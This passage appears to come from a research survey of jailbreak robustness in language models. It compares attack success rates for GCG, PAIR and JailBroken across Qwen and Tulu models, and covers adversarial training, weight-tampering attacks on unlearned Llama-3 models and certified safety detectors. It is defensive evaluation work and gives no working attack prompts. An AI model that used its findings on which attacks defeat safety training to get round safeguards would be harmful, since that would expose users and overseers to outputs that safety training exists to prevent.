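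| Model | GCG (white-box) | PAIR (queries) | JailBroken (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before these stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, first stage | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, second stage | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, third stage | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
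| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The Spearman correlation between success rates, calculated from these figures, is 0.92 for GCG and JailBroken, 0.71 for GCG and PAIR, and 0.89 for the two query attacks, JailBroken and PAIR. GCG's success rates therefore track JailBroken's about as closely as PAIR's do.

Models that took more computing to attack through queries also tended to take more to attack using the weights. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computing each attack used to reach a 50% success rate. If attacks that never reached 50% are counted as needing the most computing, the amount needed by GCG, which uses the weights, has a correlation of 0.78 with the amount needed by JailBroken and 0.67 with the amount needed by PAIR, both of which use queries.

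The order changed mainly for the two Qwen3 models. Extra safety training reduced PAIR's success from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The other seven models rank in the same order by success rate under all three attacks, apart from one tie. Those seven come from only two families and differ widely in robustness, which makes a consistent order more likely.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used requests in ordinary language, while GCG finds unusual strings of tokens. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model easier to attack that way. The original Qwen3-4B was also less robust than its GCG result implies, because PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests. SafeRL was more robust by the best attack tested, which succeeded on 83% of requests.

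The better of the two query attacks matched or beat GCG on all nine models. GCG ran for only ten steps instead of its usual 500, so a longer run might have changed both the success rates and the ranking.

Measuring an attack by the compute it uses also complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for JailBroken. The largest model was about 15 times as big as the smallest, and the compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, so GCG needed only about a third more steps. JailBroken's compute rose less partly because it includes running a judge model of fixed size.

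The five open-weight models in *SoK* show no clear agreement. Hong and colleagues tested them with 16 query-only attacks and four that need local access to the model, such as its gradients or output probabilities:

| Model | No attack | Query-only, average | White-box, average | Query-only, best | White-box, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
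| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 18.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

The Spearman correlation between the two average success rates is −0.10. It rises to about 0.6 if attacks are counted as successful only on requests that the model had handled safely without an attack. Five models are too few for either correlation to be reliable. The best white-box attack beat the best query-only attack on four of the five models, so access to the weights can help an attack that uses them well.

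The study also tested six hosted models, but only through queries. Against GPT-5.2, the 16 attacks had an average success rate of 4.7%, but the strongest succeeded 41.8% of the time, so an average can make a model look much safer than it is.

### Adversarial training on text classifiers

The clearest agreement comes from classifiers, where no judge is needed to decide whether an attack succeeded. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues adversarially trained language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as spotting spam. They used the white-box attack GCG and two black-box attacks, BEAST (which uses the model's scores) and RandomToken (which tries random strings). Each attack added only a short string to the text, and this limit acts as a rough perturbation budget.

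Training against GCG made models of every size more robust to BEAST, roughly in proportion to the gain against GCG itself. A little of this training also greatly increased the compute GCG needed. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before this training and less than 10% of the time after it.

Training against RandomToken, the weaker attack, protected models poorly against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models and helped larger models less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which analyses data from the same experiments, reports that no model of any size trained this way reached its robustness target. For models trained against GCG, the target was a GCG success rate below 10%.

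The protection also depended on where the attacker put the string. Models trained against strings at the end of a text gained no reliable protection against strings at the beginning. A model can therefore improve on both measures for one kind of change and remain weak against another.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports a similar problem in models that rank search results or grade chatbot replies. Training against one attack often failed to protect against others, although combining several kinds of training worked better. The tests included attack searches with and without gradients, each with up to 512 steps. The paper warns that lower step limits can make models look more robust than they are.

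### Attacks on activations and weights

With open-weight models, an attacker can also change the model's activations (the values it computes internally) or retrain its weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares six such attacks with five that change only the input. It tests them on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to forget hazardous biology, and measures how far each attack raises the score on a multiple-choice test.

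Success under several internal attacks correlated with success under the best input attack. Retraining did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as undisclosed attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. But two of the five input attacks use gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate query attacks.

The order changed between some of the training methods. The table shows test scores for the best version from three of the eight methods. Guessing would score 25%.

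| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |

RMU was the weakest of the three against input attacks but the strongest against internal ones. Retraining tests whether knowledge remains in the weights, not whether some input can make the original model reveal it. A successful retraining attack therefore doesn't prove that a successful input exists, even if it predicts one well.

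Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine chat models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. They found no clear correlation between internal and input attacks, but nine models are too few to rule one out.

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample of 33 models. Its white-box attack changed the token embeddings directly, which can't be done by typing text. Across model families, the attack's success rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with that of six text attacks combined. But the success rate of harmful requests sent without any attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the same six attacks. Much of the agreement may therefore reflect how readily each model refuses harmful requests. Some of the six attacks also use gradients, so the 0.90 isn't a correlation with query attacks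 alone.

### Certificates for text

Certificates for text cover a limited number of changes to words or tokens. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts randomized smoothing to word substitutions, and *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector, a separate model that flags harmful requests. In one version, the detector sees many copies of the request, each with every token hidden with probability β. Let p be the share of copies it flags. If an attacker replaces d tokens, the share stays at or above

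p − (1 − β^d).

All d replaced tokens are hidden with probability β^d, which leaves the detector's input unchanged. The bound assumes the attacker wins in every other case. If the detector flags every copy of the original request and must still flag at least half after the replacements, hiding 90% of tokens certifies six replacements, while hiding 50% certifies only one. A larger certificate therefore requires a detector that recognizes a harmful request from very few of its tokens.

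With another kind of noise, which replaces tokens at random, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 token changes. A Llama-3-8B detector had an average certified radius of 6.41 when the attacker could change only a section at the end of the text. Within these limits, the guarantee against query attacks is the same as for smoothed image classifiers. But rewriting the whole request goes far beyond these limits, and the certificate doesn't cover the chat model's reply.

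Attacks don't measure how much farther the protection extends. With 20 added tokens, Chen and colleagues' white-box attack cut refusals to at most 2% of requests on three models with deterministic defences. With randomised defences, 62% to 88% still appeared safe. They doubt those figures because 20 tokens are enough to change a request's meaning and because they think the randomness hid many successful attacks from the search.
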